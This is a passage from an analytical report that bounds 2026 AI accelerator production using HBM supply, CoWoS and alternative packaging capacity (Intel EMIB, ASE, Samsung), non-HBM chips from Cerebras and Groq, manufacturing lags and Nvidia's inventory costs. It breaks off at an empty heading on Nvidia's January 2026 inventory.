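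Sean expects memory to remain the tighter limit in 2027 because TrendForce forecasts 83% growth in CoWoS-class packaging capacity but only 42% growth in the two Korean makers' stacking capacity. The answer also depends on how much memory each package holds and how many packages fit on a wafer. TrendForce has packaging capacity rising from 150,000 to 275,000 wafers a month, and the average of those figures gives 2.55 million wafers for the year. At 16 packages per wafer, memory is the limit if each package holds more than about 165 GB. At 11 larger packages per wafer, that threshold rises to about 240 GB. Memory would therefore limit production of 288 GB packages in both cases, but would limit production of 192 GB packages only at 16 per wafer. At 11 per wafer, packaging would be the limit for 192 GB packages.

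The memory left over for other companies is hard to estimate. TrendForce's 2025 shares for the four designers add up to 95% of HBM by value, while Epoch AI puts the total at 90%. The two sources agree closely about each company, but TrendForce's figures leave $1.8 billion of HBM for other companies and Epoch AI's leave $3.5 billion, enough for roughly 450,000 and 900,000 B300s respectively. Epoch AI also puts the chance that the four designers used more HBM than its estimate of total supply at about 5%. The designers can't have used more than the actual supply, so Epoch AI's central supply figure may be too low to serve as an upper bound.

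### Memory bought ahead

HBM can be stored, unlike unused CoWoS capacity, which is lost at the end of each month. An upper bound on a year's accelerator production must therefore count HBM left over from earlier years as well as that year's shipments. TrendForce's November 2025 bulletin described customers using up earlier excess purchases and also making "safety purchases", and Nvidia's raw materials inventory probably includes HBM bought ahead.

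If the designers had started 2026 with two months' worth of the 2025 supply in stock, they would have had about 440 million gigabytes, enough for another 1.5 million packages of 288 GB. This would have increased the number of packages they could fill from the year's shipments alone by about a tenth.

A cumulative bound is less sensitive to storage. For a total of all HBM shipped from the start of 2024 to the end of 2026, only the stock held at the beginning matters. Micron put the 2023 market at about $4 billion. Even if customers had stored every stack from that year, those stacks would have added less than 4% to the roughly $113 billion that followed. The cumulative figure limits how many accelerators companies could have made over the three years, but not when they made them.

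## Packaging capacity outside TSMC's CoWoS lines

Intel, Samsung, ASE and Amkor can also join compute dies to HBM, using different forms of packaging, so a bound based on TSMC's CoWoS lines misses whatever they package on their own. These companies publish almost no capacity figures, so analysts estimate that amount from revenue and reported orders. The largest reported order, Google's for 2028, equals about 6% to 9% of TSMC's planned CoWoS capacity for that year. Nvidia could add as much as 20%, but it is still evaluating Intel's packaging.

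### Intel's EMIB

Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB) replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges set into the package substrate under the edges of neighbouring dies. The dense wiring between the dies runs through these bridges. In the standard version, power takes a long path around each bridge. That is a problem for accelerators with HBM4, which draw more current, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (2026). A newer version, EMIB-T, has vertical connections through the bridge, so power can reach the dies from directly below.

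The small bridges in Intel's EMIB waste less of a wafer than large interposers do. Intel says bridges use nearly 90% of the wafer, compared with roughly 60% for interposers. The interposer figure is about right, since sixteen Blackwell interposers cover 67% of a wafer. The research firm Bernstein estimates that EMIB costs a few hundred dollars per chip, compared with $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS on a Rubin-class processor. However, it warns that EMIB has no production record with outside customers.

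EMIB output depends on substrate supply as well as on Intel's assembly lines, a point the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo made in May 2026 about a Google accelerator planned for late 2027 (Kuo, in *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)*). Kuo also cautioned against reading too much into a reported EMIB-T yield of 90%. That figure came from validation of the technology, not from production, and Intel's benchmark is ordinary packaging, which yields over 98%. To deliver 3 million good packages, Intel would lose about 333,000 at a 90% yield and about 61,000 at 98%.

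Intel has shipped more than 150 million units that use EMIB or Foveros, its method for stacking dies, according to *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* (권, 2026). Most are presumably Intel's own PC and server processors, so the total doesn't indicate accelerator output. At a briefing on 4 December 2026, Intel said that the first customer's EMIB-T design was in initial production and that volumes would grow in 2027. It plans to spend about $2.7 billion over two years on equipment for its packaging site in Penang, Malaysia. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) notes that Intel did not name the customer or disclose the share of packages that work.

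Intel's accounts give a rough upper limit on how many EMIB packages it sold to outside customers in early 2026. Those customers paid its foundry business $174 million in the first quarter, for wafers and packaging of every kind. At an assumed $200 each, that would have bought at most 870,000 EMIB packages. The true number was probably far lower, since Tom's Hardware reported in June that no named outside AI customer was in volume production. It may not have been zero, because an Intel executive said in March 2025 that the company was already producing designs originally meant for CoWoS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB-T heads for fab rollout this year*. The executive didn't say which chips they were.

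### Who plans to use EMIB

The strongest reports concern Google's TPU. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, is working with Google on the version that Kuo calls Humufish. In May 2026 MediaTek said customers could choose CoWoS or EMIB, according to *MediaTek Adds Intel EMIB Support, Doubles 2026 Data Center Revenue Forecast*. A few weeks later MediaTek told an investor conference that its next-generation programme would use only EMIB-T, as Wccftech's *MediaTek Says Its Next-Gen Program Will Only Use Intel’s EMIB-T For Packaging* (2026) reported. By August, *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* (Liu, 2026) described the TPU's move to EMIB as confirmed.

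The volumes are less certain. The Information, citing four unnamed people, reported an order for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. Wccftech's *Google Is Reportedly A Major Intel Foundry Customer* gives 3.5 million Humufish units by the end of 2028, with a launch in late 2027. Both figures probably describe the same production, in which case adding them would double-count it. Sources also use inconsistent names. SemiAnalysis expects EMIB-T in Google's "TPU v9", while others call Humufish the v8e. Google also plans a second version with Broadcom, and that version is expected to stay with TSMC.

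In *Could Google's Next TPU Shift Back to TSMC?*, Nenni raised the possibility in June that Google might still move the packaging from Intel back to TSMC. TSMC makes the TPU's compute dies whoever packages them, so a logic bound includes these TPUs even though a CoWoS bound misses them. Kuo reported that TSMC still wanted the packaging orders too. TSMC hadn't decided how many wafers to allocate to Humufish, partly because it didn't know how many packages Intel could finish.

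Microsoft announced in November that it would use EMIB for its own Azure chips; its Maia 100 and 200 accelerators used CoWoS-S, according to 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026). Microsoft didn't specify the chip or the quantity in the announcement. The chip may not be an accelerator, since Microsoft also designs central processors for Azure.

| Customer | Product | Volume | Status | Source |
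|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | 120 mm EMIB-T package | not disclosed | initial production | GeekRadar |
| Google | TPU (Humufish) | over 3 million in 2028 | reported order | Tom's Hardware |
| Microsoft | Azure chips | not disclosed | announced | 金融界 |
| Amazon, Cisco | not disclosed | not disclosed | named as customers | 권 |
| Nvidia | Feynman, due in 2028 | up to 25% of packaging | reported evaluation | DIGITIMES |
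| Meta | MTIA accelerators | none reported | under consideration | TrendForce |

Only the first row describes packages that Intel has begun to make.

### Samsung, ASE, Amkor and UMC

Samsung calls its packaging I-Cube. One version uses a silicon interposer, like CoWoS-S, and another puts silicon bridges in a cheaper layer, like CoWoS-L. Baidu chose I-Cube for its first Kunlun accelerator, and the Japanese company Preferred Networks chose it in 2024 for a planned 2 nm design. Both companies buy far fewer accelerators than Nvidia, and Samsung doesn't publish I-Cube's capacity. Because Samsung can also make the logic dies and the HBM, an accelerator made entirely there would be missing from both TSMC-based bounds and counted only in the HBM figures.

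ASE probably has more accelerator work. It forecasts more than $3.5 billion in 2026 revenue from leading-edge packaging and testing, which it calls LEAP (Wang, 2026, *ASE sees full-year LEAP revenue topping US$3.5 billion amid tight packaging capacity*). If $3.5 billion came entirely from CoWoS-L wafers at $17,000 each, ASE would process about 206,000 wafers, or 17% of the 1.2 million estimated for TSMC's lines that year.

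The real share is probably much lower than 17%, because LEAP includes testing and later-stage work on wafers that TSMC has already counted. It also includes central processors, and 三立新聞網's *LEAP放量吞CPU大單！「這封測大廠」毛利率衝破30% 目標價喊上1050元* (2026) attributes some of the growth to large processor orders. Still, 17% isn't a strict ceiling, because ASE would charge less than $17,000 for a wafer if the customer supplied the interposers, and the same revenue would then cover more wafers.

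ASE expects its LEAP revenue to double in 2027 and has raised its planned 2026 capital spending from $8.5 billion to $10.5 billion (Wang, 2026, *ASE lifts 2026 capex to record US$10.5 billion*). Analysts attribute its growth to overflow orders from TSMC and orders for Google's TPU (三立新聞網, 2026, *CoWoS+TPU爆發！「這封測大廠」吃下台積電外溢訂單 目標價上看800元*). New packaging lines may not raise output immediately, because ASE's final test capacity is also nearly full.

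AsiaAI.FYI names Amkor and UMC as other companies that receive CoWoS overflow, but gives no volumes. Amkor packages chips, whereas UMC mainly contributes silicon interposers, on which another company mounts the dies. In October 2024, TSMC and Amkor agreed that Amkor would package chips, including with CoWoS, near TSMC's Arizona plants. Amkor's new factory there is due to begin production in 2028, so it doesn't raise a bound on 2026 production.

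### Counting one package twice

Adding up every company's capacity overstates production when two companies work on the same wafers. Suppose TSMC mounts dies on 100,000 interposer wafers and sends 40,000 of them to ASE, which cuts them up and attaches the units to substrates. TSMC reports 100,000 CoWoS wafers and ASE reports 40,000. The sum is 140,000 wafers, or 2.24 million Blackwells at 16 per wafer, but the 100,000 wafers can yield only 1.6 million.

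Capacities for the same step add together, while capacities for successive steps limit each other:

packages ≤ sum over production routes of (the smallest capacity among that route's steps)

If UMC makes 5,000 interposer wafers and Amkor mounts dies on them, the route has a capacity of 5,000 wafers, not 10,000. Where two routes share a line, the analyst has to divide the line's capacity between them. For a simpler upper limit, the analyst can add up only each company's chip-on-wafer capacity. EMIB has no chip-on-wafer step, so the analyst would add its finished packages separately. Intel offers EMIB assembly in its own plants or at outside firms, so the analyst could count EMIB capacity twice as well.

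Double counting is harder to avoid when TSMC also outsources the chip-on-wafer step, because a published total for TSMC may or may not include its partners' lines. If ASE had 17,000 wafers a month of such capacity at the end of 2026, the combined figure would be 130,000 with ASE's capacity already in TSMC's total and 147,000 without it. An upper bound should use 147,000 unless the source makes clear that ASE's capacity is included.

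### From round wafers to rectangular panels

Large rectangular packages fit badly on round wafers, so packaging companies are moving to rectangular panels. TSMC is developing a panel version of CoWoS called CoPoS. One panel can hold several times as many packages as a wafer, so "wafers per month" doesn't measure the total capacity of a company that uses both.

The table shows how many interposers fit in a straight grid on three common panel sizes, assuming a 5 mm unusable margin. The larger interposer is a 110 mm square, roughly the 14-reticle size that TSMC plans.

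| Carrier | Blackwell interposers | 110 mm interposers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 mm wafer | 16 | at most 3 |
| 310 × 310 mm panel | 25 | 4 |
| 510 × 515 mm panel | 81 | 16 |
| 600 × 600 mm panel | 100 | 25 |

A 510 × 515 mm panel holds about as many Blackwell packages as five wafers. An analyst who recorded 10,000 such panels a month as 10,000 wafers would miss capacity for 650,000 packages a month. Converting by area would still undercount, because the panel has only 3.7 times the wafer's area. The ratio also varies by product. The largest panel holds as many packages as six wafers for Blackwell, but at least eight for the 110 mm interposer. A data series that spans the change from wafers to panels therefore has to record the carrier's size and count packages of a stated size.

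Intel's EMIB substrates are already made on panels. Its new package measures about 120 × 120 mm, compared with 80 × 80 mm for the previous class. A 510 × 515 mm panel would hold 36 of the smaller packages but only 16 of the larger, so output could fall by more than half even if the number of panels per month stayed the same. Intel's "nine reticles" figure for the new package can't be used in this calculation because, according to GeekRadar, it is the combined area of the compute and memory silicon. TSMC's reticle multiples, by contrast, measure the interposer.

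### How much business TSMC could lose

TSMC says it is short of capacity, not customers. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June 2026, "It will be a long time before we can meet customer demand." Wang reported that Wei was responding to competition from EMIB when he described capacity as "extremely tight" in July. TSMC also leads in yield. Kuo says its 2026 yield target for 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages starts at 98%, the level that EMIB-T still has to reach.

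If TSMC is right, its lines will stay full and rivals' packages will add to CoWoS output, which is the worst case for a bound based on CoWoS capacity. If customers instead left and TSMC's lines stood idle, the bound would still exclude rivals' packages, but the unused CoWoS capacity it counts would make up for them.

SemiAnalysis calls Intel's EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators. Intel's finance chief said in March that the company was close to packaging deals worth billions of dollars a year. At $300 per package, each billion would buy 3.3 million packages, about as many as Google has reportedly ordered. Tom's Hardware expects custom chips such as Google's to leave CoWoS before GPUs, which need more memory bandwidth.

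TSMC plans capacity for 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2028, or 3.1 million a year. Google's 3 million TPUs would equal about 6% of that capacity at 16 packages per wafer and 9% at 11. Nvidia could have a larger effect because it accounts for about 60% of CoWoS demand in 2026. If it kept that share of CoWoS and sent a quarter of its packaging to Intel, Intel would package one Nvidia accelerator for every three at TSMC, equal to 20% of all CoWoS capacity. This is an extreme case because Nvidia is only evaluating EMIB and Feynman will not be its only product in 2028.

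### What 10% or 20% more capacity does to the bound

TSMC's 1.2 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 have room for 19.2 million Blackwell-sized packages. The next table adds equivalent capacity at other companies, then applies the limit from HBM supply, estimated from revenue at 4.5 billion gigabytes. The table's figures are in millions of packages and ignore packaging losses.

| Capacity elsewhere | Packaging limit | With HBM limit, 192 GB each | With HBM limit, 288 GB each |
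|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 19.2 | 15.7 |
| 10% | 21.1 | 21.1 | 15.7 |
| 20% | 23.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| 30% | 25.0 | 23.6 | 15.7 |

If every package holds 288 GB, memory runs out first, so extra packaging capacity does not raise the limit on production. At 192 GB per package, an extra 10% or 20% of packaging capacity raises the limit by the full amount, and memory becomes the limit only when other companies add more than about 23%. The HBM limit applies wherever the packages are assembled, so calculating it requires no information about Intel's or ASE's lines.

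That protection is weaker in a strict upper bound, because the memory supply figure of 4.5 billion gigabytes is a best estimate. The ceiling from memory makers' stacking capacity was 8.8 billion gigabytes, enough for 30.5 million packages even at 288 GB each. With that ceiling, packaging is the tighter limit in every row, so an analyst who can't rule out 20% more packaging capacity would have to raise the bound from 19.2 million to 23.0 million packages.

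## Accelerators that use neither HBM nor CoWoS

Some accelerators use no HBM, so HBM supply doesn't limit their production. Groq and Cerebras chips keep data in SRAM, fast memory that is part of the logic die. Nvidia's L40S uses GDDR, the memory in graphics cards, and Qualcomm's AI200 uses LPDDR, the memory in phones. Both types are cheaper than HBM and sit on the circuit board, so they need no interposer. Customers buy most of these products for inference. Cerebras makes too few to change a world total much before 2029, but Nvidia's Groq chips could add computing power equal to roughly a fifth of its 2025 Blackwell output.

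### Fast memory, but very little of it

A language model first processes the whole prompt (prefill) and then writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time (decode). The chip must read the model's weights from memory again for each new token, so memory speed usually limits decode. Cerebras's WSE-3 reads its SRAM at 21 petabytes per second, thousands of times faster than HBM, according to *Cerebras* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026). The company says it runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second (Cerebras, 2026). *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates that Blackwell GPUs typically give each user about 100 tokens per second.

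SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so these chips hold little data. A WSE-3 has 44 GB, only 8 GB more than one 36 GB HBM stack. Groq's current chip has 0.5 GB, so a full rack of 256 holds 128 GB, less than half as much as one B300 package.

Large models therefore need many chips. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need about 20 Cerebras wafers for its longest prompts and about 40, costing over $20 million, to serve 256 requests at once. For the price of 24 older Cerebras systems, which have about 1 TB of SRAM in total, a customer could buy five Nvidia GB300 racks, which have 100 TB of HBM in total.

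Training on these accelerators is harder still. Kwon (2026), in *엔비디아, '삼성 생산' 추론칩 '그록3' 양산 돌입…네비우스 첫 고객*, reports that Nvidia describes its Groq product as less suited to training. Cerebras markets its wafers for both training and inference, but a WSE-3 has only 150 GB per second of external bandwidth, a sixth of the NVLink bandwidth of a Blackwell package. This leaves few ways to split a large model between wafers.

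Both companies now pair SRAM chips with HBM accelerators. Nvidia's GPUs handle training and general work while the Groq racks generate answers, and Cerebras is combining its wafers with AMD and Amazon chips that handle prefill. An HBM shortage can still limit the supply of these combined systems, even though it doesn't limit the number of SRAM chips.

### Cerebras: one wafer, one chip

Cerebras doesn't cut its wafers into dies. TSMC prints an identical pattern 84 times on a 5 nm wafer and wires the patterns together, and Cerebras sells the resulting 46,225 mm² square as one chip. The formula for dies per wafer gives minus 1.6 for a chip of that size, because the estimated loss at the rim is larger than the wafer. The right formula is simpler:

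finished chips = wafers × share of wafers good enough to use

The usual yield models fail too. At 0.1 defects per cm², each chip has 46 defects on average, and the Poisson model gives a yield of about 10⁻²⁰. But Cerebras builds 970,000 small cores into each chip, enables 900,000 and routes around the faulty ones. Xie and colleagues say nearly 100% of the wafers end up in working servers. In its May 2026 prospectus, Cerebras says that yield varies and that it buys extra wafers to allow for waste, but 100% is still a good upper bound.

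The remaining unknown is the number of wafers. TSMC is the only supplier, so its shipments to Cerebras would give the number almost exactly, but neither company publishes them. The calculation below instead uses Cerebras's accounts and a parts cost of $350,000 per system. This is Xie and colleagues' estimate of the cost before memory prices rose, and it includes a memory server. Their current estimate is $450,000, but the lower cost is the right one for an upper bound. Each system of this generation, the CS-3, has one wafer.

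| Step, first half of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Cost of hardware sold | $118 million |
| ÷ $350,000 | 337 wafers sold |
| Property and equipment added, at most | $592 million |
| ÷ $350,000 | 1,691 wafers kept |
| Total | about 2,030 wafers |

The second half of the calculation covers systems that Cerebras keeps for its own cloud service. This half is an overestimate, because some of the spending it counts went on other equipment and building work. Leaving it out would be less accurate, though, since most of Cerebras's revenue now comes from renting out computing. In the third quarter, hardware sales fell to $69 million while cloud and other services rose to $142 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

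Cloud revenue also comes years after the wafers are made. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* reports that Cerebras expected to recognise only about 15% of its $24.6 billion order backlog by the end of 2027. Dividing this year's revenue by the price of a system would therefore miss most of the systems in Cerebras's cloud.

A Cerebras wafer delivers 15.6 petaflops when it skips no multiplications, or about 7.9 H100-equivalents, so 2,030 wafers equal about 16,000 H100s or 6,400 Blackwells. Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops per wafer, equivalent to 63 H100s, but that figure assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight multiplications.

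### What 750 megawatts would buy

OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 MW of Cerebras capacity from 2026 to 2028, which limits how many wafers Cerebras can deliver under the deal. A single-wafer CS-3 draws about 23 kW, so 750 MW would run at most 32,600 of them. The new CS-4 holds three wafers and draws 125 to 135 kW, or at least 42 kW per wafer, which lowers the limit to 18,000 wafers.

Using the CS-4 instead of the CS-3 hardly changes the contract's total computing power. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* reports that the CS-4 runs the same silicon at twice the clock speed. Each wafer therefore counts as about 16 H100s, or 13 if The Next Web's lower figure for its dense speed is right. At 16, the contract comes to about 285,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 260,000 for the CS-3. Either total is about 2% of Nvidia's estimated 2025 Blackwell output of 13.5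 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI would receive it over three years. If OpenAI takes up its option to expand to 2 GW, the share rises to about 6%.

These wafers wouldn't push total computing power above a bound based on the supply of logic wafers. A 5 nm wafer with 44 good dies provides 44 H100-equivalents if made into H100s and 55 if made into Blackwells, compared with 8 or 16 if made into a Cerebras chip. Moving wafers from Nvidia to Cerebras would therefore reduce peak computing power, though it might produce faster answers.

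Each WSE-3 needs 84 custom power modules from the American company Vicor, so Vicor's shipments of that part, divided by 84, would also give an upper limit on the number of finished chips. Assembly capacity would be harder to use because Cerebras says it will grow more than tenfold in 2026, with new lines at three contract manufacturers, but doesn't say from what level.

### Groq's chips at Samsung

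Nvidia took over Groq's technology and many of its engineers in December 2025, in a deal worth about $20 billion. Its Groq 3 LPX rack went into mass production in August 2026. The rack's chips, called language processing units (LPUs), use neither HBM nor CoWoS, and Samsung makes all of them, so bounds based on HBM, CoWoS or TSMC's wafers miss them. The cloud company Nebius is the first announced customer, but Nvidia has not disclosed how many racks Nebius ordered. Groq itself plans to install Nvidia's racks, according to *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026). Adding Groq's installations to Nvidia's sales would count those chips twice.

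The best volume figure is the wafer input in *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3* (Wang, 2026), which is about 10,000 wafers a month, rising above 15,000 in 2027. If the LPU is about the size of an H100 die and Samsung gets the same 44 good dies per wafer, 10,000 wafers a month would yield 440,000 chips a month, or 5.3 million a year. Nvidia's estimated Blackwell output in 2025 was 5.4 million packages.

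The two product lines would therefore be nearly equal by package count. But the 5.3 million LPUs would have only 2.6 million gigabytes of memory in total, as much as about 9,000 B300s. The gap in computing power would be smaller than the gap in memory. Assuming each LPU has half the 8-bit speed of an H100, a year's output would match the computing power of 2.6 million H100s, a fifth of the 2025 Blackwell total.

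The true output seems likely to be lower. Xie and colleagues treat about 50 LPUs as $1 million of hardware, or $20,000 each. At that price, 5.3 million LPUs would bring in over $100 billion a year, nearly a quarter of Nvidia's current revenue. That seems too much for a product that has only just entered mass production. Samsung's yield may be lower than 44 dies per wafer, or LPUs may sell for less than $20,000. An upper bound can't rely on either possibility, and smaller dies would raise the count further.

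### Cards with graphics or phone memory

Nvidia's L40S has 48 GB of GDDR6, and the server version of its RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB of GDDR7. Both work well for models that fit on one card and for generating images and video. They are poor at training large models because their memory is slower than HBM (1.6 terabytes per second for the RTX PRO 6000, compared with 3.35 for the H100) and they lack NVLink. Nvidia advertises 4,000 trillion operations per second for the RTX PRO 6000, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. The card's dense 8-bit speed is a quarter of that, about half the H100's.

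LPDDR cards offer more memory at lower speed. Qualcomm announced the AI200 in October 2025 for release in 2026, with 768 GB per card, more than two and a half times as much as a B300. Intel announced Crescent Island the same month, with 160 GB, and planned to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026. These cards can hold a large model cheaply but generate each token more slowly than HBM accelerators.

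Production volumes for these accelerators are mostly unknown. Qualcomm's first named customer, the Saudi company Humain, planned to install 200 MW from 2026, which is at most 1,250 racks at Qualcomm's 160 kW per rack. TechInsights' count of Nvidia's 2023 shipments includes 3.2 million data-centre GPUs other than H100s. If all of them had been L40S cards, which use GDDR memory and have 0.37 of an H100's 8-bit speed, they would have added 1.2 million H100-equivalents to that year's 550,000 H100s. The real figure must be far lower, because the L40S only went on sale in the second half of the year and some of the 3.2 million were older HBM accelerators. Still, a count of only CoWoS packages for 2023 could have missed a lot of computing power.

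Memory supply is a weak limit on these cards. TrendForce forecasts that HBM will make up 9% of DRAM bits by the end of 2026, which implies about ten times as much ordinary DRAM, or roughly 45 billion gigabytes a year. If all of it became LPDDR for accelerators, it would be enough for 59 million AI200s. GDDR has fewer uses, but gaming cards take much of it, and Nvidia could divert some of that supply to server cards. One RTX PRO 6000 uses as much GDDR as three RTX 5090 gaming cards, which are built around the same die.

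The number of logic wafers sets a firmer but loose upper limit on production. All these chips also need final testing, but the same machines can test other large chips, so tester-hours would limit only the combined number of chips tested. For a company that reports sales of these cards separately, revenue divided by the lowest plausible price is probably the best available upper bound.

### When buyers or rules avoid HBM

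Cerebras already advertises the shortage as a reason to buy. In its August results, the company said it needs no HBM, CoWoS or 3 nm wafers, all of which are scarce. In November its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told analysts that long waits for GPUs were creating an opening (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*).

Rising HBM prices add to the incentive to avoid it. At TrendForce's average prices, the HBM in a B300 costs about $3,900 in 2026 and would cost $8,500 in 2027. This helps SRAM designs more than LPDDR cards, because ordinary DRAM has become expensive too. Even Cerebras is partly exposed, since each CS-3 comes with a memory server holding 6 TB of DDR5, and memory prices account for the $100,000 rise in Xie and colleagues' cost estimate.

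Regulation, like a shortage, can push chipmakers toward accelerators without HBM or CoWoS. After the United States restricted H20 exports in April 2025, Nvidia prepared a version of the RTX PRO 6000 for China that used GDDR7 instead of HBM and didn't need CoWoS. Suppose an international agreement counted only chips with HBM and capped each country at 100,000 H100-equivalents. A country at its cap could add 200,000 RTX PRO 6000s and double its peak computing power without declaring any of them. It couldn't easily train a very large model on those cards, but it could run many smaller ones.

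A definition based on 8-bit speed would cover all of these designs, whatever memory they use. But a threshold low enough to include the RTX PRO 6000 could also include the RTX 5090, and inspectors would then have to track gaming cards. By contrast, a minimum memory capacity of 80 GB per chip would exclude every LPU and the WSE-3, and a minimum memory bandwidth set at the H100's level would exclude the GDDR cards.

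### Are they marginal?

Until late 2025, SemiAnalysis thought the technical weaknesses of Cerebras's design were too serious to overlook. Cerebras's small size still supports that view. The company forecasts core revenue of $940 million to $960 million for 2026, under 1% of what Nvidia earned in its latest quarter. SRAM has also almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras's SRAM capacity rose only from 40 GB to 44 GB when it moved from 7 nm to 5 nm, and newer processes would add little. Prompts, however, are getting longer. In a sample of about 432,000 coding requests, Xie and colleagues found that almost half exceeded the length limit on Cerebras's public service.

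They changed their minds because customers were paying for speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Opus 4.6 that was at most 2.5 times as fast, and SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its AI budget on it in April 2026. OpenAI's contract and Nvidia's $20 billion for Groq are stronger evidence of demand for speed. However, new software is also making ordinary GPUs faster at this kind of work.

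| Source of accelerators | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, first half of 2026 | at most 2,030 | at most 16,000 |
| Cerebras for OpenAI, 2026–2028 | 18,000–32,600 | 260,000–285,000 |
| Nvidia's GDDR cards, 2023 | at most 3.2 million | at most 1.2 million |
| Groq 3, one year at 10,000 wafers a month | 5.3 million | 2.6 million, if each is half an H100 |
| For comparison: Blackwell, 2025 | 5.4 million | 13.5 million |

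On these figures, Cerebras adds little to total accelerator production, and this would be true even if OpenAI took the full 2 GW. Groq's output is too large to leave out, so a production bound meant to cover all accelerators needs a separate count of the wafers Samsung processes for Groq. If Samsung's input rises to 15,000 wafers a month in 2027, the same assumptions give 7.9 million LPUs, or 4 million H100-equivalents.

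## Dating production: lags, work in progress and inventories

A wafer that Samsung starts for Groq in December 2026 won't yield finished chips until 2027. Other accelerators take months to make too, so a production bound for a given year has to match finished packages with inputs from an earlier period. Sales in a given year also differ from production in that year, because some chips sit in stock for months and some never sell.

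### From wafer start to server

| Stage | Usual time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | 12 weeks | often longer |
| Wafer test and dicing | 2–3 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| CoWoS packaging, final assembly and testing | 8 weeks | 6–10 weeks |
| Building the package into a server | no estimate | – |

The fabrication time is a rule of thumb for advanced processes. The times for the next two stages are assumptions from Epoch AI, whose model ends at the packaged chip. Nvidia (2026) lists server manufacturers among its direct customers, so an accelerator can count as sold before its server is finished.

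For logic wafers, the lag depends on whether the analyst measures from the start or the end of fabrication. In its first analysis, Epoch AI placed fabrication about 16 weeks before shipment. Its later method uses 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, and measures from the finished wafer because TSMC's revenue comes from wafers it has shipped. The 16 weeks can't run from the wafer start, because subtracting the later 10-week lag would leave only six weeks for fabrication. Adding 12 weeks of fabrication to the 10-week lag gives about 22 weeks from wafer start to sale.

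An analyst who estimates wafers from TSMC's revenue should therefore use a lag of about 10 weeks, and one who has a plant's record of wafer starts should use about 22. For CoWoS capacity, the lag is about 8 weeks, counted from when a package enters the line. HBM has to be ready when the package enters the line but may have arrived earlier, so its lag is 8 to 16 weeks.

These lags also change over time. In 2023, Nvidia's H100 wafers waited in TSMC's die bank, which lengthened the logic lag but not the packaging lag.

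### Why growth makes lags matter

If output is steady, a lag hardly affects the count, because one quarter's production looks like the next. If output grows by a fraction g each quarter and the lag is L weeks, the error from ignoring it is:

error = (1 + g)^(L ÷ 13) − 1

| Growth per quarter | 8 weeks (packaging) | 10 weeks (finished wafer) | 22 weeks (wafer start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 4% | 9% |
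| 10% | 6% | 8% | 17% |
| 20% | 12% | 15% | 36% |

Growth of 20% is realistic. Nvidia reported that its revenue rose by that much in the quarter to 25 October 2026, though revenue also depends on prices and product mix. For the following quarter, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). That would be a 12% rise in total but only 4% per week, because the quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. With 4% growth, the error from an 8-week lag falls to under 3%.

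Epoch AI accounts for the packaging lag by assigning two-thirds of the CoWoS and HBM in each quarter's sales to the previous quarter. If a company sells 1 million packages in one quarter and 1.2 million in the next, Epoch AI assumes the company packaged 1.13 million in the first quarter (a third of 1 million plus two-thirds of 1.2 million).

The lag also changes annual totals. TSMC could start about 645,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, but those started in the last eight weeks were finished in 2026. Counting wafers by when they were finished removes about 125,000 from the end of 2025 and adds only 66,000 from the end of 2024, when capacity was smaller. That leaves 586,000, or 9% fewer. The 5.4 million Blackwells in the earlier worked example are therefore packages started in 2025, and the number finished that year would be about 4.9 million.

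When capacity is growing, an upper bound on finished packages should use the shortest plausible lag. A six-week lag gives 601,000 wafers. Ignoring the lag gives a looser but still valid bound. But if capacity is shrinking, ignoring the lag makes the bound too low, because packages started when capacity was larger are still being finished.

### Reading a balance sheet

To get from sales to production, an analyst has to add the change in finished stock:

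packages finished = packages sold + finished stock at the end − finished stock at the start

The stock figures must include chips that the company has written off but still holds. Nvidia doesn't publish its stock in units, but it does report the value of its inventory in three classes:

- Raw materials are parts that it has received but not begun to use, such as HBM and substrates.
- Work in progress covers everything from a bare die to a package in final testing.
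- Finished goods are complete products that it has not yet sold.

Inventory is valued at what it cost to make, so an analyst can estimate the number of accelerators in it by dividing its value by the production cost of each one. Dividing by a selling price of $33,000, the lowest assumed earlier for a Blackwell in a rack, would give about a fifth of the true number. The bill of materials below calculates the production cost by adding up the cost of each part. It uses the wafer prices, yields and packages per wafer from earlier sections, and $13.40 per gigabyte for HBM.

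| Cost per package | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | $398 | $795 | $795 |
| HBM | $1,889 | $2,573 | $3,859 |
| CoWoS | $429 | $1,063 | $1,063 |
| Packaging losses | $84 | $492 | $635 |
| Other parts (assumed) | $700 | $700 | $700 |
| Total | $3,500 | $5,623 | $7,052 |

Epoch AI puts the H200 at $3,480. The two figures share several inputs, so their agreement is mostly a check on the arithmetic.

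### Nvidia's inventory in January 2026

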